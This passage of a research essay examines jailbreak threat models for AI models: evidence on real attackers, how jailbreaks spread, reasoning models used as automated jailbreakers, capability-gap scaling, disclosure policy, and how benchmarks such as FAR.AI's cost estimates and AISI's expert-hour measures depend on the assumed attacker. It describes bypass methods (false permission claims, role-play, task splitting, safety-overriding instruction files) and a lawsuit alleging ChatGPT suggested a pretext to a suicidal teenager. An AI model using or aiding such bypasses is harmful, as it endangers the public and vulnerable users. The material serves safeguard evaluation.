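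Old prompts still circulate, however. Stevens's *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* summarises what the security company Bitsight found on forums, code repositories and messaging channels between July 2025 and July 2026. Some of the prompts dated from 2023, and many early ones had often failed even when new. But Bitsight also saw people experimenting with disguised text, automatic retries and systems that try several models in turn. These experiments are the clearest sign in the field evidence that some would-be attackers are moving towards more elaborate methods.

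It is unclear how many of them use these methods successfully. People on forums may exaggerate, particularly if they have something to sell. In the February edition of its tracker, Google describes Xanthorox, an underground service whose sellers claimed to have an independent AI model. It actually relied on jailbroken commercial models.

Xanthorox also suggests that some skilled jailbreakers may be the people selling tools like it. A seller has to find a new bypass whenever a developer blocks the old one, or lose the business. Customers' prompts could look ordinary because the seller has already bypassed the safeguards, so researchers who see only those prompts would underestimate the skill involved.

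### Users in distress

Court cases concern a very different kind of user. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT sometimes directed him to sources of help, but that he got past its refusals by giving an innocent reason for asking. They also allege that ChatGPT had suggested this kind of reason to him.

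OpenAI denies responsibility. In a November 2025 court filing, it said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had violated its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. These are both claims made in litigation, not court findings.

If the parents' account is correct, this bypass took no technical skill. In its defence, OpenAI treats the teenager as someone who circumvented a protection, which would make him an attacker under most definitions of a jailbreak. But he was also the person the protection was meant for, so the developer should have aimed to notice his distress whatever reason he gave. A threat model based only on the attacker's skill would miss this.

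OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A lonely person who talks to a chatbot for months could therefore weaken its safeguards without trying to, which in a threat model would look like an attacker's persistence.

The filings can't show how common such cases are, because lawyers select the messages they quote and families are much more likely to sue after a death than after a conversation in which the safeguards worked. Still, one proven case would show that a vulnerable user can get past a refusal, and a developer wouldn't need to know how often this happens before trying to prevent it.

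### Who is missing from the records

The Talos logs come from people who failed to protect their own files. If careful people also use more elaborate jailbreaks, the logs will make those jailbreaks look rarer than they are. Suppose 1,000 people misuse coding assistants, of whom 800 use simple methods and 200 use elaborate ones. If 10% of the first group and 1% of the second leave their logs exposed, researchers will find 80 simple cases and two elaborate ones. Elaborate methods would then make up 20% of the misuse but only about 2% of the logs. (These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

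Skilled attackers can be careless too, so the logs could well include some very capable people. The state-backed Iranian group that posed as a student, for example, gave Gemini a script containing the address of its control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt its campaign.

The AI companies' reports have a different bias. Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 publication "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. An ingenious new jailbreak would presumably have qualified, so the simplicity of the reported methods is stronger evidence that such jailbreaks are rare than it would be in a random sample. But a company might withhold the details of an effective technique so that others can't copy it.

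A more serious problem is that companies can report only the misuse they detect, and a jailbreak that gets past both the model and the classifiers is less likely to be noticed. Companies do have other sources. Anthropic, for example, found the operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from outside investigators. But those sources probably work better for propaganda, which people eventually see, than for a private conversation about a weapon.

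AI companies also see only how people use their own products. In May 2026, Google reported that criminals had probably used AI to find and exploit a previously unknown software flaw, but it didn't believe they had used Gemini. Any record of how they got another model to help would be held by another company. Logs from an attacker's own computer, by contrast, can show the person switching models after a refusal.

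The table sets out how far each kind of evidence can answer questions about skilled attackers.

| Evidence | What it can show about skilled attackers | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco Talos' logs | Some capable hackers rely on simple stories and split tasks | What careful hackers do, or how common each method is |
| Google's reports | Known state-backed groups have used copied prompts and false identities on Gemini | What those groups do on other models, or what undetected groups do |
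| Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 | One state-backed group got serious help through role-play and split tasks | How hard the prompts were to write, or whether the group was typical |
| Guru and colleagues' study of banned accounts | Technical skill had only a weak relationship with risk among these accounts | How the users got past Claude's safeguards |
| OpenAI's October 2025 report | People with programming knowledge can work around a refusal by asking for components | Whether more skilled users escaped detection |
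| Shared prompts and forum posts | Some people refine jailbreaks for months or try to automate them | Which techniques skilled people keep private |
| Self-harm lawsuits | Almost nothing, since the users weren't skilled attackers | How a determined attacker would behave |

### Do simple methods work only against weak safeguards?

The records don't show how many of these people could have used harder methods if simple ones had failed. The Talos logs also don't allow a comparison between better-defended and worse-defended models, because Talos doesn't report how often people got past each model's safeguards.

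After a refusal, several people made up a better story, one switched to a model without safeguards, and others gave up. None of the cases above clearly shows someone responding with the kind of optimised search that researchers use in adaptive attacks. But Bitsight's observations suggest that some people are already interested in automating the process.

False claims may also be unusually easy to use for hacking, because blocking them might also stop legitimate security testing, as in the LayerX example. In IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, Nick Biasini of Talos asked how a developer could support legitimate testers while keeping criminals out.

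Guru and colleagues say Anthropic now directs the riskier kinds of security work through a programme that verifies defenders. This might make an unsupported claim of permission less useful, although a criminal could still steal a verified account. Such claims should also be less effective for requests that almost nobody has a legitimate reason to make, such as help with building a biological weapon. Their success in hacking is therefore weak evidence about how people would get past safeguards in biology.

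Anthropic's 2026 publication offers a limited test of stronger safeguards. Its misuse cases run from December 2025 to August 2026, and only one, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved the company's Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic says safeguards on these models greatly reduce their ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. But Fable 5 came out only in June 2026, so outsiders could have used it for at most three of the nine months. Some misuse may also have gone undetected.

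At least one criminal group, which Anthropic calls GTG-50020, worked hard to get access to a better model. It attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased version of Claude, all of which failed. The group had already stolen API keys from an AI vendor by planting instructions in the vendor's automated testing system, which takes considerably more skill than claiming to have permission. Developers who conclude from the prompt logs that attackers lack skill could overlook skilled attackers who steal access.

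## If a jailbreak takes skill to find, can unskilled people still use it?

A jailbreak can take an expert weeks to find, but using it for one's own request may only take copying and pasting. Some of the state-backed hackers in Google's reports pasted jailbreak prompts from the internet into Gemini, so they didn't need to know how to write one. According to IT Brief, Anthropic's severity framework scores how easy a jailbreak is to discover separately from how much skill it takes to use.

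This distinction seems to remove the need to choose between a sophisticated attacker and an average user. If an expert finds a universal jailbreak and shares it, anyone who copies it can get past the safeguards too. In the sum over classes of attacker, the discovery raises b, the chance of getting past the safeguards, for a class with a very large N. Researchers could then test only against experts, because an expert has to find a jailbreak before anyone can copy it.

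Some jailbreaks reach far more people than others. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 people a day try a jailbreak from a public forum and 20% get it to work. If the developer blocks it after one day, 100 people will have succeeded. If blocking it takes ten days, 1,000 will have. If the finder keeps it private, only the finder succeeds. A red team would report the same result in all three cases, that a universal jailbreak exists.

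Whoever found the jailbreak may also have had resources that ordinary users lack. To help the UK AI Security Institute look for universal jailbreaks in biology, OpenAI gave it prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without certain guardrails, and access to the reasoning of its safety monitors. OpenAI also switched off some safeguards and enforcement measures during testing. An attack that testers find this way might work for anyone with an ordinary account, or it might fail once those measures are back on.

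A high cost of discovery may not protect a model for long. FAR.AI says in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that its prices measure how hard a jailbreak is to find with its toolkit, not what one would sell for. If one person spent $14,000 finding a jailbreak and posted it, everyone else could get it for free.

### How skill passes from one person to another

Published techniques can save an attacker most of the work. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his red team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) described attacks on two models released six months apart. The team broke the earlier one in about ten minutes with a public attack it already knew. The later one took more than seven hours. Davies's colleagues are experts, so a novice might have needed longer than ten minutes to find and apply the right attack to the earlier model, but wouldn't have had to invent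 anything.

People can also build new jailbreaks from published ones. *From safety research prompt to cross-model universal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a universal jailbreak that combines techniques others had already published. FAR.AI's toolkit combines such techniques automatically.

Mentions of jailbreaking on criminal forums rose by 50% in 2024, according to Kishon (2025) of the security company KELA, though mentions measure interest rather than success. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) reports that the forum activity still consists mostly of unstructured prompting. The more advanced cases relied on instruction files that turn a coding assistant into a hacking tool or override its safety controls. A file is about as easy to copy as a prompt, so forum users could adopt this method too.

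Experts can also teach people to jailbreak. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram is training its members in jailbreaking to help them design explosives and plan attacks. If the reports are accurate, this is more worrying than a shared prompt, because a trained person can adapt when a prompt stops working. But training takes longer than sharing a prompt, and trained people no longer count as average users.

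Paid services require the least skill from the user. Enterprise Security Tech (2025) reported on two new versions of WormGPT, a brand of chatbot for criminals, built on existing models, including xAI's Grok. Customers reached such tools through underground forums and Telegram bots. As with Xanthorox, the seller handles the bypass and has to keep it working.

### Models that jailbreak other models

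A user might also be able to have an AI model do the jailbreaking. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) tested this with four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. For each of 70 harmful requests, on subjects ranging from cybercrime to poisons, they gave the reasoning models a goal and detailed instructions, then let them hold ten-turn conversations with nine target models without further supervision. Three language models, two of which were also targets, scored the answers from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

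The overall success rate of 97.14% means that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced a top-scoring answer. The success rate against a particular model could be much lower. At least one attacker got a top-scoring answer from DeepSeek-V3 on 90% of requests and from GPT-4o on 61%, but from Claude 4 Sonnet on only two of the 70. The attackers differed almost as much. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one target on 90% of requests, while Qwen3 235B succeeded on only 13%, largely because it tended to reveal its tactics to the target.

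Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have made jailbreaking cheap and accessible to non-experts, but their study included no non-experts. They refined the attacking models' instructions through extensive pretesting and included advice on persuasion and handling refusals. A model given only a brief order to jailbreak the target didn't appear able to succeed. The attacking models also mostly used the strategies in their instructions and showed little creativity.

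The attack therefore still took skill, but the skill went into writing the instructions for the attacking model. Anyone who had those instructions could probably run the attack, so Hagendorff and colleagues had good reason to withhold them. Anyone else would have to write instructions that work. The attack also required a capable attacking model. When DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, received the same instructions, only four of the 900 answers it obtained got the top score.

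These answers may also have been less useful than their scores suggest. Hagendorff and colleagues checked some by hand but couldn't confirm that all were accurate, and the jailbreak tax gives some reason to expect errors.

### The capability gap

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models to study how success depends on their relative capability. They trained 22 open-weight models to stop refusing, so that they would cooperate as attackers. They then ran four automated attacks, modelled on human methods, against 29 targets, with up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests.

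Their measure of capability was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. If the attacker's score is A and the target's is T, both between 0 and 1, the capability gap is:

gap = ln(A / (1 − A)) − ln(T / (1 − T))

The gap is zero when the scores are equal and negative when the target is more capable. For most targets, the attack success rate followed a sigmoid, or S-shaped, curve:

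attack success rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(k × gap + b))

The success rate is low when the target is far more capable than the attacker, rises steeply as the attacker catches up, and levels off once the attacker is well ahead. The constant k sets how steep the rise is, and b is lower for a target with stronger safeguards. This b is different from the b in the sum over classes of attacker. Across targets, the median k was 1.73 and the median b was −0.79.

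Panfilov and colleagues used these values to forecast how well human red teamers would do against future models, assuming that a person would score 89.8% on the test. The formula gives a human attacker a success rate of 64% against a model that scores 80%, 31% against one that matches the human score, 11% against one that scores 95%, and 2% against one that scores 98%. Panfilov and colleagues therefore expect human red teaming to become much less effective as models become more capable than people.

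No human red teamers took part in the experiment. The forecast represents a person as a language model with a human's test score and is based on the assumption that current automated attacks represent what people can do. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people apply what they learn from one jailbreak to the next. People also use software. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes Davies's team using a custom algorithm to send one system thousands of automated prompts until it gave a recipe for a lethal mixture. The team also got hacking tips from the newest version of ChatGPT in about six hours.

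Davies disagrees with the reasoning behind the forecast. He attributes most of the improvement in safeguards to companies' deliberate investment, not to smarter models. In a competition that the Institute ran with the company Grey Swan AI, more capable models were slightly harder to jailbreak, but capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in Davies's data. His team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about ten minutes to jailbreak it for other harmful requests. Capability can't explain that difference, because both tests used the same model.

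Some of the results from Panfilov and colleagues support him. Four early Llama models resisted attackers far more capable than themselves, probably because of their safety training. Newer models also tend to be both more capable and better defended, so it is hard to tell whether a target's capability or its defenses reduce an attacker's success. This problem affects the forecast, which keeps the attacker fixed and changes the target, much more than the curves for individual targets. Each of those curves compares different attackers against the same target, so there is good evidence that a more capable attacking model does better.

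The results for attacker models matter more for average users. When a company releases a more capable open-weight model, people can download it and use it as a stronger attacker, so existing products become easier to jailbreak even though their safeguards haven't changed. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting deployed systems after such a release. However, a user whose attacker model is weaker than the best commercial models would be less likely to succeed in jailbreaking them.

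Special training might overcome this disadvantage. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) cites attacker models with only a billion parameters that jailbroke much larger models. Panfilov and colleagues reply that models trained to attack one target often do poorly against newer ones. An expert might therefore have to keep retraining the attacker, but people without that expertise could use each new version.

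### What slows the spread

Wide sharing makes a jailbreak more dangerous but also easier for the developer to notice. In a report on its ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter set of protections against misuse, Anthropic says it pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen login details. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and some methods let them block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

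Not every developer responds quickly to jailbreak reports. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. FAR.AI also expects attackers to try other companies' models when one refuses, so a jailbreak that one developer has blocked may still work elsewhere.

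Account bans probably do more to stop people from finding jailbreaks than from using them. Someone searching for a jailbreak sends many suspicious prompts, any of which the developer might notice, while someone who copies a reliable one may need to send only a single prompt. The developer can later search its records for a known jailbreak prompt and ban everyone who used it, but those users will already have their answers.

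Keeping a technique private prevents copying as long as nobody else finds it. FAR.AI held back some of its attacks. The LessWrong post also omits the prompt, though its author worried that even a general description might let a malicious reader reconstruct the attack. A technique based on a new idea will probably stay secret longer than a combination of public ones.

Some techniques are hard to copy because an expert has to steer the conversation. Most of the successful human attacks in the study by Li and colleagues took more than one turn, and a transcript of such a conversation may be of little use to someone who gets different replies. The need for skilled steering is a weaker barrier than it used to be, because models can now do some of the steering. Hagendorff and colleagues used attacking models that adjusted to each reply without human help, and these jailbroke several widely used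 models, though rarely Claude 4 Sonnet.

Defenders can make automated steering harder too. Hagendorff and colleagues added a reminder to every message the target received, telling it to refuse if the conversation had moved towards something harmful. Only five of 900 attacking messages then produced a top-scoring answer. They didn't test whether the reminder made the model less helpful to legitimate users.

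### Should the finder publish?

Publishing the details of a jailbreak lets every developer whose model has the same weakness fix it, and lets outsiders check what companies claim about their safeguards. But it also gives everyone else a working method they can copy until developers fix the weakness.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that finders have too few safe alternatives. They say only OpenAI and Anthropic provide concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. For weapons-related jailbreaks, OpenAI and Anthropic both require finders to be accepted into a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Neither agreement clearly allows a finder to warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

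As a result, many finders post their jailbreaks on the social network X, and a malicious finder might prefer to sell theirs. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is a partial exception. It pays nothing, but anyone can report to it without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let people who find jailbreaks describe their work in general terms after the developer fixes the problem or a set period passes. They also want an independent organisation to grade reports and notify all affected developers at once, as the CERT Coordination Center has done for software flaws since 1988. Both authors have a stake in this, since Barton-Cooper's report went unanswered and Gleave runs FAR.AI. Still, their proposal seems better than permanent secrecy or immediate publication.

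Delaying publication may still work less well for jailbreaks than for ordinary software flaws. As Rando argued, a patch often leaves the underlying weakness in place, so someone who copies jailbreaks could turn a description of an old one into a new one. Withholding a jailbreak also protects very little if all its components are already public. The case for delay is strongest when the jailbreak depends on something new and the developer can fix it quickly, and weakest for open-weight models, because the developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

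### When nobody needs the jailbreak

Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Van hamme noted that users can also download versions that no longer refuse requests. If such a model does a task well enough, an expert's jailbreak of a better-defended product adds little to what an average user can already do.

How much these models help unskilled people is less clear. The security company BI.ZONE tested the attack code they write, and its head of threat intelligence, Oleg Skulkin, says in *Dark AI* that the best scripts had broken or only partly working components and the worst didn't run. He thinks the models can speed up an experienced attacker's work but can't make up for a novice's lack of expertise. So a novice who wanted working code would still have a reason to look for a jailbreak of a better model, although that reason will weaken as open-weight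 models improve.

### When an expert's discovery becomes an average user's tool

Unskilled people are most likely to be able to use an expert's jailbreak when it works as a fixed prompt, or when someone has built it into software that handles the conversation. The jailbreak also has to reach them before the developer blocks it, and the model's answers have to be useful to someone without domain skill. A universal prompt on a public forum could meet these conditions if it works on a model whose developer ignores reports. A paid service can meet them for longer because the seller keeps replacing the jailbreak.

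The same conditions are much harder to meet for the best-defended models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report one that gets the model to help with cyberattacks. If whoever found it keeps it private and OpenAI fixes it, average users will never have it, and a test that assumes they do would overstate the risk from them.

Researchers still have to choose which attacker to assume, even when they distinguish between finding a jailbreak and using one. A developer who plans for average users has to consider what experts are likely to give them. Average users can also come up with successful methods themselves, since the novices in the study by Yu and colleagues got past refusals with disguises they had thought of on their own.

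## How does the assumed attacker change an evaluation and its result?

Testers choose an attacker, sometimes without saying so, when they decide which prompts to send, when to stop, what to count and what to conclude. They have no common standard to follow. According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective or to compare them across models. Two competent teams that assume different attackers can therefore get very different results from the same model.

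| Choice | If the attacker is an average user | If the attacker is sophisticated |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Plain requests, simple rewording, perhaps well-known jailbreaks | Whatever the testers can devise against this system, including automated search |
| Attack budget | One attempt or a handful | Days of work or thousands of attempts |
| Measure | The share of requests the model answers | Whether the search succeeds, and how much time or money it takes |
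| Claim that a good result supports | Few people who ask without special skill will get harmful help | An attacker with this budget and these methods will probably fail |

Some tests combine the two columns. Scale AI's *Fortress* has more than 1,010 adversarial prompts written by experts, on subjects such as weapons, terrorism and financial crime. Each has a harmless counterpart, so the test also measures over-refusal. But the prompts are fixed, so a good score is evidence about someone who has an expert's prompts and doesn't adapt them after a refusal.

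### What repeated attempts do to the result

The number of attempts an attacker gets can matter as much as the wording of the prompt. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts (p = 0.01, k = 100). A tester who sends each prompt once would report only the 1%. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), the International AI Safety Report put the success rate of prompt injection at about 50% when attackers get ten attempts. If those attempts were independent, the success rate for a single attempt would be only about 7%.

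Testers can also use the formula to interpret a test in which every attempt fails. If n independent attempts all fail, testers can be 95% confident that p is below roughly 3/n. After 100 failures, p could still be almost 3%, and an attacker who also made 100 attempts could have up to a 95% chance of success. To be equally confident that this attacker's chance is below 5%, testers would need about 5,800 failures in a row, so a test has to be much larger than the attack it is meant to rule out.

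Like the learning and account bans mentioned earlier, differences in difficulty between requests keep real attempts from being independent. Suppose a model answers 1% of harmful requests on average. It might answer every request 1% of the time, so someone who repeats a request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting an answer. Or it might always answer one request in 100 and never answer the other 99. A person with one request in mind would then have a 1% chance of getting an answer, however many times they repeated it. A test that sends each request once can't distinguish these two models.

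Similar jailbreaks also tend to fail together. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI's full report on its tests, corrects for this when estimating what a jailbreak costs to find. It measures the overlap between two jailbreaks as the number of techniques they share divided by the number that appear in either. Ten variations on one idea then count as little more than one jailbreak, because an attacker who has failed with nine of them has learned that the tenth will probably fail too.

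The formula is most reliable for someone who resubmits the same prompt in new conversations to a model whose answers vary at random. It is much less reliable for an expert who changes the attack each time.

### How two systems can change places

The choice of attacker can also reverse which of two systems ranks as safer. In a hypothetical example, system A answers 2% of plain harmful requests but resists a long search for jailbreaks. System B answers only 0.1% of plain harmful requests, but a $300 search finds a jailbreak that works on 80% of those requests.

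If ordinary users send each system 100,000 plain harmful requests, A answers 2,000 and B answers 100. A test that assumes an average user would rate B as 20 times safer. An attacker with $300 who wants answers to 20 particular requests can expect 16 from B and fewer than one from A, so a test that assumes this attacker would rate A as much safer.

The example only makes sense if A answers the same 2% of requests whenever anyone asks, perhaps because its developer misjudged which requests it should refuse. The developer could probably fix that more easily than B's weakness. If A instead answered every request 2% of the time at random, someone who asked 100 times would have an 87% chance of an answer, and A wouldn't resist a long search.

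Which system is safer overall depends on how many ordinary users and how many attackers use it. A gives ordinary users 1,900 more harmful answers than B does, while each attacker gets about 15.6 more from B. If every harmful answer does the same harm, the two systems do equal total harm when there are about 122 attackers. If an answer does ten times as much harm when an attacker gets it, that number falls to about 12.

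In a small example from FAR.AI, the ranking of two models on cyberattack requests reversed when the assumed attacker changed. Timm and colleagues sent four models 360 harmful requests without any jailbreak, ten times each, to imitate a naive user who repeats a question until the model answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered one of the 360. GPT-5.6 Sol answered one of the 72 cyberattack requests and Gemini answered none, so Gemini looked slightly better on those. A random search then found 18 universal jailbreaks for Gemini, including some for cyberattacks, and none for GPT-5.6 Sol.

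One answer is far too few to show that GPT-5.6 Sol handles plain requests worse, and it could be a scoring error. But the plain-request test did not indicate how much the two models differed under attack.

It did separate Grok 4.5, which answered 15 of the 360 requests, from Claude Fable 5, which answered none. All 17 answers from the four models were to technically precise requests that didn't state a harmful purpose, and none were to the 180 requests whose wording made the purpose obvious. A plain question from someone with domain skill, like the biologist in the earlier example, may therefore be more likely to get an answer than one from a novice.

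### Prompts that resemble ordinary text

Boreiko and colleagues fix the attacker by limiting what the attacker may type. As described earlier, they reject prompts that contain improbable sequences of words. They measure improbability as perplexity, which they calculate for every run of eight tokens in the prompt:

perplexity = (∏ 1 / P(wₙ | wₙ₋₁))^(1/7)

P(wₙ | wₙ₋₁) is how often token wₙ follows token wₙ₋₁ in a trillion tokens of websites, books, forum posts and computer code. The product covers the seven neighbouring pairs in the run. If each pair had a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity would be 100. The filter rejects a prompt if any run has a perplexity above 38,276, which is a very generous limit. The researchers also record how much computation each attack uses, to compare attacks at equal amounts of computation.

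Boreiko and colleagues adapted five attacks to this rule and tried each on 300 harmful requests. The two optimisation-based attacks did better than the three designed to produce fluent text, even though the rule seemed to favour fluent text. The fluent attacks succeeded on only 10% to 19% of requests, averaged across the ten models. The attack that combines a template with random search succeeded on 82%, and the one that optimises a string of characters succeeded on 24%.

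The choice of attack also changed which model looked safer. Against PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request in readable prose, Llama2-13b gave harmful help on 2% of requests and Gemma-7b on 8%. Against the template with random search, Llama2-13b did so on 91% and Gemma-7b on 45%. A tester who used only readable prompts would have recommended Llama2-13b, even though it gave harmful help about twice as often against the strongest attack.

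Despite its emphasis on ordinary text, this threat model assumes a sophisticated attacker, who may have full access to the model's internals and can run a long automated search. The filter checks only neighbouring pairs of tokens, so a string of common pairs can pass even if it is nonsense as a whole and no user would type it. The filter would also reject text from some ordinary users. When the researchers translated the harmful requests, it rejected 69% of the Finnish versions and 29% of the German ones, compared with 0.3% of the English originals.

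Boreiko and colleagues also disagree with FAR.AI about whether forcing attackers to use more computation counts as protection. They compared their filter with one that uses the target model's own estimate of how likely a text is. In a test on 50 requests, the best attack succeeded 62% of the time against both filters but needed about 4.5 times as much computation against the model-based one. They say this creates a false sense of security because it makes successful attacks harder to find without making them less common. Needing more computation can still stop an attacker with limited resources, but a factor of 4.5 wouldn't deter many people.

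### Known techniques, one attempt each

MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark simulates an attacker who borrows a known technique and sends one prompt. It measures the resilience gap defined earlier. All 39 models tested scored worse under attack than in their ordinary safety ratings, so borrowed techniques gave attackers some advantage against each of them.

The gap may understate that advantage, because it averages over many techniques and a real person can pick the best one. Suppose nine of a benchmark's ten techniques never work and the tenth works on half of all requests. The share of safe answers drops by only five percentage points, but anyone who copies the tenth technique gets an answer half the time. People on a jailbreaking forum can usually see which prompts others recommend.

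A later release from MLCommons describes how to build such benchmarks but doesn't report new scores. It sorts attacks by how they manipulate the model and requires each attack to fit exactly one category, so that different organisations can run the same test. It also recommends checking the automated judge separately for each type of attack, because a judge that does well on average can still regularly miss one type. These steps should make results easier to reproduce and defend.

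The method still covers only single-message attacks through the public interface, with no memory of earlier conversations. It excludes the follow-up questions that human testers in the study by Li and colleagues relied on for most of their successful attacks. A model with a small resilience gap could therefore do badly against an unskilled user who keeps talking.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) assumes a much stronger attacker and measures how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI reported a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, which matches the rise from ten minutes to more than seven hours that Davies described. These appear to be AISI's latest figures of this kind, since a list of its posts up to 26 October 2026 includes no second edition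 of the report.

The increase applies only to the models with the strongest safeguards, and only to certain categories of request. AISI's experts still found universal jailbreaks for every system they tested, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

Measuring time lets a developer compare the result with the attack budget in a threat model. The novice whom Clymer and colleagues describe spends more than two weeks on a misuse attempt, so that person would easily have time for seven hours of searching. But it was an expert who needed seven hours, and nobody knows how long a novice would need or whether the novice would ever succeed. AISI's figures can't be converted into an estimate for average users.

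Luck also affects how long a search takes. Suppose two models are equally hard to jailbreak and an expert has the same chance of success in every minute of work. In a single search of each, the later model would take at least twice as long as the earlier one a third of the time, and at least 40 times as long only about 2% of the time. A 40-fold difference is therefore hard to attribute to luck, but a twofold difference would be very weak evidence that one model is harder to jailbreak unless several people had repeated the search.

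Experts' skill and tools also change from one test to the next. A team that has broken ten systems will probably break the eleventh faster than a newcomer would, so its times can understate how long new safeguards would hold off most attackers. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software now does part of the search, an hour of expert work may achieve far more than it did in 2025. Future times will be hard to compare with earlier ones unless AISI also reports how much computation its experts used.

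### The price of a search

FAR.AI assumes an attacker with good tools and little skill, and reports the cost in dollars. Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards requires a model to withstand widely available jailbreaks that other developers' safeguards already stop. A model that fails can readily be jailbroken in ways that better engineering would prevent. Passing supports a much weaker claim, because the model might still fall to an attack outside the standard.

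The toolkit contains 67 techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online communities. Timm and colleagues rarely copied prompts word for word because they expected developers to have blocked the exact versions in circulation. The techniques can form more than 100 million combinations. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that one experienced red teamer put together.

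To save money, they tested the combinations in stages. Each combination first had to succeed on at least four of eight harmful requests in a domain, and then on at least half of another 24. They tested the combinations that passed both stages on all 72 requests in that domain, and counted those that succeeded on at least 75% as universal jailbreaks.

On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations and 77% of the expert's were universal in at least one of the five domains. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. An expert would need one or two tries on average to find such a combination, while someone choosing at random would need about 16 on Grok and 56 on Gemini. Neither approach found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

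The prices mentioned earlier, about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, are what the researchers spent on average for each universal jailbreak they found by random search. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the $58 attack as working in every domain, but the full report counts any jailbreak that works in at least one domain. Random search found none for biology on any of the four models.

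Averages of this kind can mislead, because a real attacker needs only one jailbreak and has to check that it is reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated costs for two imaginary attackers. A careful attacker tries each combination on eight requests and runs the full test only if at least half succeed. A wasteful attacker runs the full test, which takes 103 attempts, on every combination. The expected cost is roughly:

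cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried

They then increase the estimate if the successful combinations closely resemble one another.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, careful | Grok 4.5, wasteful | Gemini 3.1 Pro, careful | Gemini 3.1 Pro, wasteful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | None found | None found | None found | None found |
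| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

The wasteful attacker pays more than ten times as much as the careful one for cyberattacks on Gemini, although the model and the techniques are the same. The estimate also depends on how cost is defined. FAR.AI's announcement lists a cyber jailbreak for Grok at $24, far below either estimate in the table. Changing the assumptions didn't change how the models ranked, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the prices.

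These prices cover only the fees for using the models. They leave out the attacker's time, the cost of building the toolkit and the risk of losing an account partway through.

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the researchers are 95% confident that finding a universal jailbreak by this method would cost more than $14,200, if one exists. This lower bound depends on the size of the search. With no successes in 1,000 random combinations, the true share of successful ones is probably below 0.3%, by the 3/n rule above. A larger search with no successes would have produced a higher bound for the same models, so the figure doesn't show which of the two is better defended.

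The result for biology needs more caution. Timm and colleagues compared their automated judge with human labels and found that it missed about a third of the real jailbreaks in biology. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every request would appear to work on only 67% of them, below the 75% threshold. The judge probably makes fewer mistakes when an answer is clearly harmful, and the same method did find ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Still, it may have missed some universal biology jailbreaks. The researchers also didn't check whether the answers were accurate, though they cite recent work suggesting that jailbreaks reduce accuracy less in more capable models.

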